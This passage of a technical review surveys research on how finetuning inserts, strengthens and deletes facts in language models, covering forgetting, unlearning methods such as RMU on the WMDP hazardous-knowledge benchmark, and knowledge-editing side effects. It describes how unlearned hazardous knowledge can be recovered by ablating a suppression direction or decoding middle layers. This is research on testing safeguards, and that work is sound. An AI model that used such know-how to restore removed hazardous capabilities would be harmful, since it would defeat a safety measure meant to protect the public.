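| Known only | All | – | 0.999 | 0.958 |
| Known and unknown | All | 0.946 | 0.990 | 0.780 |
| Known and unknown | MLPs | 0.941 | 0.997 | 0.782 |
| Known and unknown | Attention | 0.010 | 0.946 | 0.931 |

When the training data contained both known and unknown facts, the model first learned the question format, and its accuracy on held-out facts peaked at 93%. That accuracy then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. Training on known facts alone did not cause this drop. Two larger models showed the same pattern, ending at 85% to 86% accuracy on held-out facts when the training data included unknown facts and 95% to 97% when it did not.

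This is a weak test of strengthening, because HighlyKnown facts leave little to strengthen. Kaplan and colleagues attribute the high score on the trained known facts to the model learning the question format. We can conclude that training a model on facts it knows well does little harm to other facts it knows well, but not that strengthening a weakly known fact is equally safe.

Rehearsal also made the model worse at recalling other facts that it knew only weakly. Before finetuning, it answered about 16% of held-out WeaklyKnown questions correctly. That fell to 4% to 5% after training on known facts alone, but only to about 14% after training on the mixture. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training on facts the model knows well favours a way of retrieving them that works badly for weakly known ones, but they did not test this explanation.

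### Why new facts displace old ones

Finetuning on new facts could disrupt the attention that carries information from a name to the answer, or it could overwrite associations in the MLPs. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of both. They trained a small transformer on biographies of 64,000 invented people, then finetuned it on new people. Its accuracy on the original people dropped sharply within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing the old biographies back in helped the model recover later but did not prevent the initial drop.

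Throughout this, the attention patterns (how much each position attends to the others) barely changed. Zucchet and colleagues then trained a single MLP, without attention, to match 8,192 random keys to values. When they added new pairs, it lost the old ones in much the same way. This suggests the damage is mostly in the MLPs, although a stable attention pattern doesn't rule out changes in what the attention heads copy.

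Kaplan and colleagues' freezing experiments support this more directly. Training only the MLPs reproduced both the learning and the forgetting, while training only attention produced almost none of either. In their measurements for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training the whole attention block prevents forgetting, although they write in one appendix that it does not.

Kaplan and colleagues treat the network as a linear associative memory to explain which old facts training damages. As in the toy memory with the Space Needle and the CN Tower, a training step on one subject disturbs another in proportion to the overlap between their keys. The disturbance also grows with how strongly the step pushes the network towards the answer, which explains why rehearsing a known fact does so little damage. With only two possible answers, a step on an answer that already has a probability of 0.95 disturbs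 a neighbouring fact about 20 times less than a step on one at 0.01.

To test the role of overlap, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of invented places. Some had names that resembled those of real cities, such as "Bergadena", while others had random identifiers. With a million new facts, the city-like names reduced accuracy on held-out facts by 39 points and the identifiers by no more than 4, so the number of new facts can't be the whole cause. They also made names that were partly city-like and partly random. With 10,000 facts of each kind, the loss in accuracy rose steadily with the names' similarity to real cities inside the original model, from 2.1 points to 10.3.

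They propose two remedies. If finetuning doesn't need to teach the model any facts, a developer can freeze the MLPs. If it does, self-distillation works better: the developer trains the model on known facts for one epoch, keeps a frozen copy, and then penalises differences between the model's output probabilities and the copy's during later training. With self-distillation, the model learned 93.4% of the unknown facts and kept 90.8% of the held-out ones. Penalties and limits on the weights allowed similar learning, but the model kept at most 83.4% of the held-out facts.

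### Facts the model half holds

Finetuning brings out a fact faster if the model already has some trace of it. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 medical terms and their codes in a standard catalogue, such as "ataxia" and HP:0001251. Before training, they sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the model as having latent knowledge of the code if at least one answer was correct.

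The model learned codes with latent knowledge after 2.9 epochs on average and the others after 11.4. Among the codes with latent knowledge, those with at least 10% correct samples took 1.0 epoch, and those with fewer took 3.4. Latent knowledge still predicted faster learning after the researchers adjusted for how often terms and codes appeared in the medical literature. This adjustment matters because a model is more likely to have seen common terms before, which could have produced the same pattern.

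Latent knowledge also predicted which facts improved without any training on them. In a second catalogue, the researchers left 379 codes out of the training data. The model learned only 22 of them, mostly ones it had occasionally given before.

In an appendix, Zucchet and colleagues describe an experiment that comes closer to deliberate strengthening. They trained a model on 128,000 invented people, 8,000 of whom appeared eight times as often as the rest. The model learned the frequent people well but got only about 50% of the attributes right for the others. Further training on those others raised the figure to nearly 70%, without the sudden loss of old knowledge that training on new people causes. Because the model had initially gotten about half of these attributes wrong, the further training must have inserted some associations and strengthened others. Even so, the result suggests that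 adding knowledge about a familiar subject is less disruptive than adding a new subject.

### Whether strengthening and insertion lie on one scale

These results suggest that strengthening and insertion may be the same change from different starting points. If the other answers' logits stay fixed, raising an answer from probability $p$ to 0.9 requires raising its logit by

$$\log\frac{0.9}{0.1} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

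Raising an answer's probability to 0.9 takes an increase in log-odds of 2.2 from a probability of 0.5, 4.4 from 0.1, 9.1 from 0.001 and 13.7 from 0.00001. The required increase does not jump at the point where the answer becomes the model's most likely one and we start to call the change strengthening. The learning speeds that Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi measured are consistent with this, as is the finding of Slocum and colleagues that false claims were easier to implant when they were already plausible to the model.

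Side effects also depend on the starting probability. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time, each ending in a keyword. One text associated joy with the colour vermilion, and the trained model also described polluted water and human skin as vermilion. This spillover increased as the keyword's probability in its text before training decreased. It was common when that probability was below about 1 in 1,000, with very little above that level.

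This threshold does not match the line between strengthening and insertion. A word with a probability of 0.01 is usually not the model's first choice, so teaching it is an insertion, yet by this measure the word behaves like a known one. The push on the logit, $1-p$, is almost the same at 0.001 as at 0.00001, so it doesn't explain the threshold by itself. A less probable word may cause more spillover because it receives nearly the full push for longer.

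There are four reasons to doubt that a single scale is enough:

- **The old answer.** An insertion may have to overcome a rival, and the new answer's probability alone doesn't show how strong that rival is. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight models invented facts and then trained them on changed versions. The models gave the new answer when asked an open question, but when asked to check a statement they accepted both the new answer and the old one as true. Strengthening leaves no superseded answer behind.
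- **The weights involved.** Training only attention handled known facts but could not insert new ones. Most of what it taught was probably the question format, so this is suggestive at best.
- **The effect on untrained facts.** Practice on MaybeKnown facts improved recall of others like them. Inserting one arbitrary fact gives a model no information about another.
- **The damage.** If strengthening were just a smaller insertion, it should do less harm everywhere. But training on known facts alone suppressed WeaklyKnown facts far more than training on the mixture did.

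The scale accounts well for how much training an association needs and how strongly it disturbs its neighbours, but less well for retrieval, which finetuning can improve or impair for many stored facts at once. Strengthening probably both makes a particular association stronger, as insertion does, and makes stored knowledge easier or harder to retrieve.

### Whether a strengthened fact is harder to change

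No published experiment appears to have strengthened a fact in a trained model and then tested whether it resisted deletion or overwriting better than a similar fact left alone. The associative-memory model of Kaplan and colleagues predicts some protection, at least against accidental damage. In their approximation, the chance that the model forgets fact $h$ while learning others is

$$\Pr[\text{forget } h] \approx g\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right)$$

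where $g$ is a decreasing function, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m_h$ is the lead of the right answer's logit over its strongest rival, $S_h$ is the total squared overlap with the new subjects' keys, and $d$ is the number of dimensions in a key. Strengthening increases the lead $m_h$. In line with this, MaybeKnown facts lost 21 points of accuracy during training on new facts, compared with 13 for HighlyKnown ones.

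Davidson and colleagues tested durability more directly by varying how long they trained models on invented facts before switching to unrelated ones. Models trained longer on the invented facts remained better at recognising them after the switch, but their ability to produce them unprompted still collapsed.

Evidence on deliberate deletion comes from facts that were strong from the start. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained small GPT-2 models on 10,000 invented biographies, repeating one group's biographies ten times as often as the others. They then used gradient ascent to unlearn the answers to questions about these people. In the smallest model, accuracy on questions about employers fell below 20% for both groups. But when the model was given the start of a biography to complete, its accuracy was still about 20 percentage points higher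 for the group it had seen more often. In OLMo-7B, a larger model trained on real text, frequent facts such as well-known capitals were also harder to unlearn.

This suggests that repetition protects a fact mainly along routes that the deletion doesn't target. But the extra exposure came during the original training, when the rest of the network was still forming, so strengthening a fact later may not have the same effect. Studies of models that process images as well as text also found that the effects of unlearning depend on whether the knowledge came from pretraining or finetuning. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), finetuned knowledge collapsed within the first epoch of unlearning, while pretrained knowledge declined slowly. In *PULSE* (2025), unlearning finetuned knowledge reduced general ability by at most about 10%, while unlearning pretrained knowledge reduced it by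 over 90%.

Being well known doesn't always protect a fact. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports that facts about popular entities were more likely than others to become wrong after an update to a nearby fact. The paper measures an entity's popularity by how many other facts point to it, so facts about popular entities may be more exposed to interference as well as better learned. Inserted facts seem to show the opposite tendency. In a small manual analysis, *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that the edits lost in later finetuning tended to involve rarer words.

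Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's data can't settle the question either. Of 43 codes that the model knew at the start, it got 24 wrong at some point during finetuning. Codes in the training data were about 90% less likely to be lost at any given time than codes left out. Latent knowledge made no measurable difference, but with so few codes, the estimate was compatible with anything from strong protection to a large increase in risk. The benefit of being in the training data also came from rehearsal during the same finetuning, so it doesn't show that a fact strengthened beforehand would survive once rehearsal stopped.

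A direct test would start with facts the model knows equally well, strengthen half of them, and then try to delete them all. It would need more than one deletion loss, because gradient ascent starts slowly on very probable answers and could make a strengthened fact seem harder to delete, while the bounded loss could make it seem easier.

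## What deleting a fact leaves in the weights

When a model stops answering "Seattle", training may have removed the fact from its weights or added something that blocks the answer. In the toy memory the two were the same, because the deletion subtracted Seattle's value from the matrix that stored it. If training instead subtracts that value in a later layer, the answer disappears just as completely, but switching off the later change restores it. Researchers have to look inside the model to tell which happened.

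### Flooding the signal

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains a model's internal vectors instead of its answers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\,\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\,\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2$$

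where $h_\theta(x)$ is the model's vector at one chosen layer, $h_{\theta_0}(x)$ is the original model's vector there, $u$ is a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, and $c$ is a large constant. The first term pushes the vectors for all texts in the forget set $F$ towards the same meaningless point. The second keeps the vectors for the retain set $R$ where they were. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it.

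In terms of the linear memory, RMU is an insertion because it gives every hazardous key the same new value, $c\,u$. Unlike gradient ascent, it therefore has a fixed target. The unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on the biology and cybersecurity questions and kept most of their general knowledge. Linear probes trained on half of the questions did only slightly better than chance on the other half. Even so, Li and colleagues remarked that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three layers.

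*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from 2024, supports that suspicion. The two researchers compared the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr before and after RMU. On hazardous prompts, the vectors of the two versions diverged sharply at layer 8, where those of the unlearned model also became much longer. The researchers averaged the differences between the two versions' vectors to find the direction of this change. When they stopped the unlearned model from adding to its vectors in that direction, it produced coherent sentences again instead of gibberish, and it regained about 71% of its lost score in biology and 45% in cybersecurity.

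The repair did not recover the rest of the score. When asked for a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a certain drug, the repaired model gave a fluent but false answer that none is known. The researchers suggest that RMU turned some useful neurons into sources of junk, though their preliminary tests of this were inconclusive. The published code changes only the value vectors of the MLPs, so a neuron that used to add a relevant fact on hazardous topics may now add part of $c\,u$ instead, and blocking the junk doesn't restore the old value. If the suggestion is right, RMU adds junk that obscures the signal and also overwrites some of the weights that produced it.

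Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, trained a small decoder on each layer's vectors to write out the answers to some of the forgotten questions, then tested it on the others. In RMU models, the decoders could reconstruct sensitive content from the middle layers, even though linear probes had indicated that unlearning succeeded. A linear probe's failure is much weaker evidence of erasure than a decoder's, because it shows only that the probe couldn't correctly rank the four options in a multiple-choice question.

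### Putting the original parts back

Other deletion methods train on the answers, so the change could be anywhere in the network. In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) looked for it by separately restoring the MLPs' value vectors, the coefficients that multiply them, and the attention.

They made LLaMA2-7B and OLMo-7B unlearn ten well-known concepts each, such as Harry Potter, using gradient ascent with a retain loss and a preference-training method. They then restored five consecutive layers at a time and measured how much closer the model's logits came to those of the original:

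$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error after restoration}}{\text{squared error before restoration}}$$

| Restored component | Recovery |
|---|---|
| MLP value vectors, any layers | Below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, middle or late layers | 0.3 to above 0.4 |
| MLP coefficients, last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Attention outputs and MLP coefficients together | Above 0.9 at best |

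Hong and colleagues concluded that the deletions left the stored knowledge intact and changed how the model retrieves it. The first row is good evidence that the deletions didn't consist of changes to the values, except in the case of RMU, which does change them. The other rows are harder to interpret because the restored coefficients and attention outputs came from the original model, which still contained the knowledge. Restoring them in the last layers may simply put the answer back into the unlearned model.

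The same problem affects a study of image classifiers. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, applied 12 unlearning methods to a vision transformer so that it no longer recognised one class, such as birds. They identified the features most specific to that class and moved each one from its value in the unlearned model towards its value in the original:

$$\hat{h}_j = h_j^{\text{unl}} + 10\,(h_j^{\text{orig}} - h_j^{\text{unl}})$$

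Most methods failed this test. Several classifiers went from 0% accuracy on the deleted class to nearly 100%. The clear exception was EU-K, which resets whole layers and stayed at 0% throughout.

However, a classifier that started from the pretrained network but never trained on the new dataset's bird class also reached 95.7% to 99.6%. Jang and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which had already taught the network what birds look like. But a factor of 1 would have copied the original features, and a factor of 10 far overshoots them, so the test may also produce the answer in a network that doesn't contain it.

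These results apply only partly to language models. A network can recognise a bird from general visual features, but it can't work out the Space Needle's city from general knowledge of towers. Jang and colleagues warn that other architectures may distribute information differently. Researchers still need to run any restoration test on a model that never learned the deleted material as well.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, include such a model and also reverse the direction of the patch. They copy vectors from the unlearned model into the original one, which still knows how to read them. If the original can still produce the answer, the information must have survived in the unlearned model's vectors or in the layers that follow the patch in the original. To separate these, they repeat the test with vectors from a model that never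 trained on the facts. For each layer $l$, they calculate

$$\text{erased share}_l = \frac{\Delta_l^{\text{unlearned}}}{\Delta_l^{\text{never trained}}}$$

where $\Delta_l$ is the drop in the answer's log-probability after the patch. They limit the share to between 0 and 1 and average it over the layers, giving more weight to those that carry more of the fact. A cut-off of 0.77 best separated models that had trained on the facts from models that hadn't.

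The table shows scores for Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU's questions about invented authors. For each method, Lee and colleagues used the settings with the best combined score for forgetting, privacy and general ability.

| Method | Erasure score |
|---|---|
| UNDIAL (training towards a lowered logit) | 0.87 |
| AltPO (preference for plausible other answers) | 0.82 |
| SimNPO | 0.74 |
| Preference training towards refusals | 0.69 |
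| RMU | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.52 |
| Ordinary training on refusals | 0.25 |

Deletion is therefore a matter of degree, and most methods don't reach the cut-off. Training a model to say "I don't know" barely changed the stored facts, except on yes-or-no questions, where the score was 0.62. Training on plausible alternatives changed them more. Both methods insert a new answer, but they leave different amounts of the old fact, so we can't tell how much is left just by calling a deletion an insertion.

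RMU's score probably overstates how much it erases. If its vectors contain junk, copying them into the original model will disrupt the answer even if the edited model still stores the fact, and the score counts any disruption as erasure.

### A network small enough to measure

In a large model, nobody can list everything that contributes to an answer. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, built a network in which they could. It compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. Sixteen features can't all be at right angles in four dimensions, so some must share directions. In the simplest case, features A and B point in opposite directions along one axis. Leaving out the other features, the network's output for B is

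$$\hat{x}_B = \max\big(0,\; q\,(x_B - x_A) + b\big)$$

where $q$ is the strength of B's effect on its own output and $b$ is a constant called the bias.

Erasing this axis would delete A along with B. Any linear edit that removes B and preserves A exactly must amplify some inputs by at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the overlap between the two directions. At an overlap of 0.6 this is 1.25, the same factor by which protecting the CN Tower enlarged every edit in the toy memory. At 0.99 it is about 7. If the two directions are opposite, no such edit exists.

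A smaller change is to leave the axis alone and silence the output. Samanta and colleagues froze the network's compressed representation and penalised its output for B. In all 100 networks, $q$ stayed positive, so B still raised its own score, but the bias kept that score below zero, where the output is cut off. They measured how well the output separated inputs with B from inputs without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After suppression, this measure was 0.505. Restoring only the old bias raised it to 0.815, not far below the roughly 0.85 that matched networks had reached before suppression.

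A larger output alone does not count as recovery. Replacing the cut-off with an absolute value also raised B's output, but the increase was largest for inputs that contained A and not B. The score was 0.159, much worse than guessing.

The result changed when the representation was also trained. The length of B's contribution to the compressed vector fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias no longer helped. Most of this drop came from the retain loss, which trains the other features. Training the 15 other outputs with no penalty on B reduced B's length to 0.0025, while training B's output alone reduced it only to 0.176. B adds noise to the other outputs, so the network reconstructs them better when B is smaller. Even after B shrank, a decision-tree probe could still detect it, with a score of 0.72 compared with 0.93 before.

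This mechanism depends on B being unrelated to everything the network keeps. In a language model, the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle helps predict other text about the tower, so a retain loss may preserve that fact rather than weaken it. The single-bias repair also did little in a network with one more layer, where it raised the score only from 0.51 to 0.54. Samanta and colleagues don't claim that language models work the same way, but their experiment shows that a standard deletion penalty can leave a usable signal behind a threshold.

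### Deletion as an added suppressor

These results suggest that deleting a fact often means inserting something that suppresses it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, tested this most directly. They estimated each neuron's influence on the correct answer as

$$A_i = h_i \, \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial h_i}$$

where $h_i$ is the neuron's activity. A positive value means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative one that it works against it. Erasure should shrink the positive influences. In Llama-3.2-3B, after deletion with gradient ascent, preference methods or RMU, the negative influences had usually grown much more than the positive ones had shrunk. The new suppressors appeared mainly in the parts of attention that decide which positions to read from, where they could cut the link between a subject and its attribute.

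Some of this growth may come from the measure itself. A probability's sensitivity to its logit, $p(1-p)$, rises from 0.09 to 0.22 as $p$ falls from 0.9 to 0.33. That would magnify both positive and negative influences even if no neuron had changed its role, and Yang and colleagues found that some positive influences also grew. This effect wouldn't explain their second result. They projected the middle layers onto the vocabulary and checked whether the right answer scored above a random wrong one. After gradient ascent with a retain loss, the right answer scored higher only about 20% of the time in layers 18 to 27. If the model had lost the fact, that figure would be about 50%, so those layers still distinguished the right answer but now pushed its score down.

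In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) add an explicit suppressor to the model. They find the direction that distinguishes prompts about a person from other prompts, add a module that shrinks activity along it, and then train a LoRA adapter to imitate the result. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of indirect questions that recovered information about the person fell from 64% to 20%. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model never produced the person's name, but words associated with the person became three times as probable as before. The researchers claim only to have weakened the representation, not to have deleted it irreversibly.

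*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaces the random target in RMU, an unlearning method, with one built from a concept's direction in the model's activations. The deletion then also adds side behaviours to the model, which depend on the concept chosen. The paper acknowledges that the method may only mask the knowledge superficially.

If this reading is right, a typical deletion is more like an insertion than like learning in reverse. Both leave the old association largely in place and add a signal that overrides it at the output, which is also why a ROME-edited model could return to "Joe Biden". An insertion adds a signal for a particular new object, while a deletion only has to suppress the old one.

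### Methods that aim at erasure

The reading describes what common losses tend to produce, but other losses can have different effects. Yang and colleagues' method, SSIUU, combines gradient ascent and a retain loss with a penalty on the growth of negative influences. It reduced positive influences across many parts of the network, and the middle layers ranked the right answer at chance instead of below it. SSIUU trains on the influence measure, so an improvement in that measure proves little. Better evidence comes from retraining on a tenth of the deleted facts, which brought back 15% of the others, compared with 48% without the penalty.

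Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, PARS, instead trains decoders to extract the deleted content from several layers, while training the model to make those decoders fail. One test question was what year a celebrity's stag party took place. After unlearning with NPO, the model gave the wrong year, but a decoder at layer 28 still gave the right one, 2005. After PARS, the decoder produced an unrelated phrase.

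Erasure may also be incomplete in ways that such tests don't target. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) separates a model's internal vectors into the directions along which they vary most and the many along which they vary little. Unlearning mostly changed the high-variance directions and left the low-variance ones as they were.

### What probes miss and what they find by mistake

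Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that a model's final vector can still contain a fact even when its output carries no information about that fact. The last matrix $W$ turns the vector into logits. If moving the vector along some direction $v$ adds the same amount to every logit, the probabilities don't change, so information along $v$ doesn't affect the output. The theorem doesn't show that deletion methods usually work this way, but because it is possible, checking a model's outputs isn't enough to confirm that a fact has been erased.

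A probe can also overstate how much was erased. In one case from Lee and colleagues, projecting the middle layers onto the vocabulary gave an erasure score of 0.80 for the answer "historical fiction", while patching gave 0.21. The deletion had apparently rotated the information into a form that the original model's later layers could decode but the fixed projection couldn't.

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, found a failure that an auditor could more easily mistake for erasure. After they trained a model against a probe, a new probe classified every held-out text wrongly. Reversing the new probe's answers gives an accuracy of 100%, so the information was still in the model.

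Their main experiment found a trace that survived every deletion they tried. They taught a small transformer nine secrets and then used MEMIT to edit the weights that held them. The probability of recall fell from 0.978 to less than 0.0001, yet a probe still distinguished the secrets from control texts perfectly. They also trained a model that knew the secrets to imitate one that had never learned them. It stopped reciting the secrets, but the probe still scored 0.922 on it, compared with at most 0.661 on the model it imitated.

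The probe can detect that a model memorised a text, but it can't recover the text itself. The model may not use the signal that the probe detects. In Pythia-70M, removing the probe's direction at one layer greatly weakened the signal there, but the model still reproduced memorised texts almost as well as before. A network with random weights, which had memorised nothing, also showed more than half of the pretrained model's average signal. A positive result therefore needs a comparison with a model that never saw the text, as in the imitation experiment.

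Probes are also limited because they measure activations, not weights. If a suppressor stops attention from joining "Space" to "Needle", the later layers never receive the key for the tower, and a probe on those layers finds no trace of Seattle even if the matrix that stores the fact is unchanged. Deeb and Roger define removal in terms of the weights, so no probe on a fixed set of prompts can show that a deletion meets their definition.

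## Side effects on related and unrelated facts

If someone edits a model to place the Space Needle in Paris, its outputs should also put the tower in France and still give the right height. A change can fail by altering facts that should have stayed the same, or by not carrying over to rephrasings and consequences of the fact it targets. For deletion, researchers call these failures over-forgetting and under-forgetting.

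The experiments in *KnowledgeSmith*, the study that put editing and unlearning into one formula, are the main direct comparison of the two operations' side effects. Luo and colleagues tested 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters on biology, economics, history and physics. For each subject, they had GPT-4o build a hierarchy from broad ideas at the root to specific ones at the leaves, and write multiple-choice questions for every level. In biology, for example, they tried to change the discovery date of the DNA double helix from 1953 to 1955. They used AlphaEdit for editing and ReLearn for unlearning, with 1 to 10,000 training examples.

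They also asked open-ended questions, used GPT-4o to grade the answers, and sorted the failures into six kinds:

| Failure | Editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Old fact remains (under-forgetting) | 20% | 35% |
| Related facts change (over-spreading) | 35% | 15% |
| Contradictions | 30% | 12% |
| Worse on unrelated tasks | 18% | 10% |
| Worse at following instructions | 22% | 18% |
| More hallucination | 5% | 4% |

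Luo and colleagues conclude that editing enforces the new fact more strongly than unlearning does but also disturbs related facts more, and that unlearning often leaves the old fact in place.

The clearest support comes from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Editing with 1,000 examples at the middle level of the hierarchy reduced Llama-3.2-3B's score from about 59% to 25%, which is chance level, whichever subject the edit concerned. Llama-3-8B stayed at 63% after three of the four edits but dropped to 24% after the physics edit. The 70-billion-parameter Llama stayed at 81%. Unlearning barely changed the scores of all three models.

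Edited and unlearned models scored almost the same on other tests. On TruthfulQA, which measures hallucination, edited models averaged 76.1% and unlearned ones 76.0%. The score for following instructions fell from 63.0% to 48.6% after editing and from 62.9% to 49.1% after unlearning.

### How far the model moves

Luo and colleagues also measured how far each change moved the model from its original state. The first three measures in the table rise with that distance, while the last, centered kernel alignment (CKA), falls because it measures similarity.

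| Measure | Unlearning, 1 example | Editing, 1 example | Unlearning, 10,000 examples | Editing, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.014 | 0.140 | 0.883 | 0.652 |
| L2 distance | 0.013 | 0.054 | 0.948 | 0.633 |
| Fisher score | 0.014 | 0.101 | 0.919 | 0.647 |
| CKA | 0.917 | 0.958 | 0.692 | 0.714 |

With one example, unlearning changed the model less than editing did by the first three measures, but more by CKA. With 10,000 examples, unlearning changed it more by all four. The values are logarithms rescaled to between 0 and 1 for each model, so they show which change was larger but not by how much.

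Average KL divergence for unlearning had already reached 0.805 at 100 examples and rose only to 0.838 at 1,000, so the averages don't show the abrupt reorganisation that Luo and colleagues describe at around 1,000 examples. They describe editing as a smooth adjustment. In the results for Llama 3, however, the scores for root-level edits are identical from 10 examples to 10,000, so the extra examples apparently had no effect, which may explain the smoothness.

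### Weaknesses of the comparison

The evidence that editing over-spreads and unlearning under-spreads depends heavily on how Luo and colleagues scored it. They calculated both scores from accuracy on multi-hop questions, which approach the fact through an intermediate step. If that accuracy is $a$, then

$$\text{over-spreading (editing)} = 1 - a, \qquad \text{under-spreading (unlearning)} = a$$

If an edited model and an unlearned model both answered 75% of these questions correctly, the edited model would score 25% for over-spreading and the unlearned model would score 75% for under-spreading. The scales on the plots run from 18% to 28% for over-spreading and from 72% to 82% for under-spreading. These ranges mirror each other, as we would expect if the two kinds of model hardly differed.

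The captions of the failure table describe its figures as percentages of observed failures, but the editing column adds up to 130% and the unlearning column to 94%. Overlapping categories could explain the 130% but not the 94%. The difference in contradictions between editing and unlearning is also much smaller in a separate measurement, where the plotted rates for both methods lie between roughly 22% and 30%.

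The accuracies on the changed subjects differ by multiples of 4.17 percentage points, which implies 24 questions per test. A model guessing among four options will usually score between 8% and 42% on such a test, and most of the results are in that range. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on biology after unlearning was 16.67% at every level and for every number of examples. An intervention that changes nothing has no effect that could spread, so some of the under-forgetting may be unlearning that didn't work.

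Some of the data also look wrong. For both Mistral models and Gemma-7B, the accuracies after editing and after unlearning match to the second decimal in every entry. Two different algorithms are very unlikely to produce identical results, so one set of figures is probably a copy of the other.

We also can't learn much about the effect of hierarchy from the paper. Over-spreading is worst at higher levels according to the introduction, but at lower levels according to the results section. The levels are also unclear, because the question of when scientists discovered the double helix appears under the root in one place and as a leaf in another. Each subject also seems to be represented by a single fact, so the finding that knowledge of history resists change may apply only to the date of the Declaration of Independence.

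The study's main limitation for comparing operations is that ReLearn taught the models a replacement fact, which is an insertion by the definitions used here. The study therefore mostly compares two ways of inserting. An appendix adds gradient ascent, which does delete, and another editor, MEND, but reports only accuracies for them. Some accuracies rose after gradient ascent, including root-level accuracy in economics, which went from 29% to 37.5%, a difference of two questions.

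In another appendix, Luo and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from their main text. When they changed five facts in a row, accuracy on the first edited fact fell from 55.0% to 53.5%, while accuracy on the first unlearned fact fell from 54.2% to 27.2%. They therefore call unlearning "inherently more disruptive". But if these accuracies measure knowledge of the old fact, the larger drop could mean that the deletion was finally taking effect.

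Luo and colleagues didn't test strengthening, although their formula covers it. The closest evidence is that finetuning on well-known facts mostly harmed weakly known ones.

### Rotation and shrinking

Luo and colleagues explain the difference in spread by the geometry of the weight matrices. They use the singular value decomposition, which Xie and colleagues applied to attention heads. This decomposition writes a matrix as $W = U \Sigma V^{\top}$, where $V$ contains the input directions, $U$ the output directions and $\Sigma$ the stretch factors. A change to $W$ can alter the stretch factors, rotate the directions, or do both.

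Suppose the toy memory holds only the Space Needle's city, so that $W = v_{\text{Seattle}}\,k^{\top}$. Then $W$ has one input direction, $k$; one output direction, $v_{\text{Seattle}}$; and a stretch factor of 1.

| Change | New matrix | Stretch factor | Output direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert Paris | $v_{\text{Paris}}\,k^{\top}$ | 1 | Turns by 90° |
| Delete Seattle | 0 | 0 | None left |
| Strengthen Seattle by 20% | $1.2\,v_{\text{Seattle}}\,k^{\top}$ | 1.2 | Unchanged |

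In this memory, insertion rotates directions, deletion shrinks them and strengthening stretches them. Luo and colleagues describe real models similarly. They say that editing rotates the matrix's directions in a controlled way and rescales them mildly, which redirects facts but can also shift neighbouring ones. Unlearning sharply shrinks some directions, which weakens what the matrix can express along them without redirecting it.

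Their own observations fit these labels poorly. The directions before and after an edit remained highly similar, so editing rotated them little. After unlearning, the alignment was less stable, which suggests more rotation. But ReLearn taught a replacement fact, so under the toy memory, both methods should cause rotation. The difference more likely comes from the algorithms, since AlphaEdit calculates a confined update to chosen matrices while ReLearn finetunes the model. The link between geometry and spread is also only an interpretation, because the study didn't vary one to see whether the other changed.

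### Insertions that fail both ways

Better measurements suggest that inserting a fact changes too few of the facts that depend on it and too many of those that don't. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both failures in the same edits in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. If an edit moves an athlete to a new team, for example, facts that depend on the team should change, but the athlete's nationality should not. Across five editing methods on GPT-J, an average of 62.5% of the dependent facts took their new values, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same also changed.

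AlphaEdit updated 66.8% of the dependent facts but disturbed 71.2% of the others, the most of any method, even though it is designed to protect existing knowledge. This is probably because it protects keys sampled from Wikipedia text, while an athlete's name produces much the same key for both team and nationality, so editing one can disturb the other. GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph to identify what else should change, did better on both measures, updating 68.2% of the dependent facts and disturbing 54.5% of the others.

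Huang and colleagues also found that facts that should have stayed the same changed more often when their keys were close to the edited fact's key, as the toy memory predicts. Dependent facts updated best when their keys were moderately close. A single change to the matrix can't easily give two nearly identical keys different new values. These findings are correlations across naturally occurring facts, so other properties of closely related facts could also contribute to the results.

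### How deletion fades with distance

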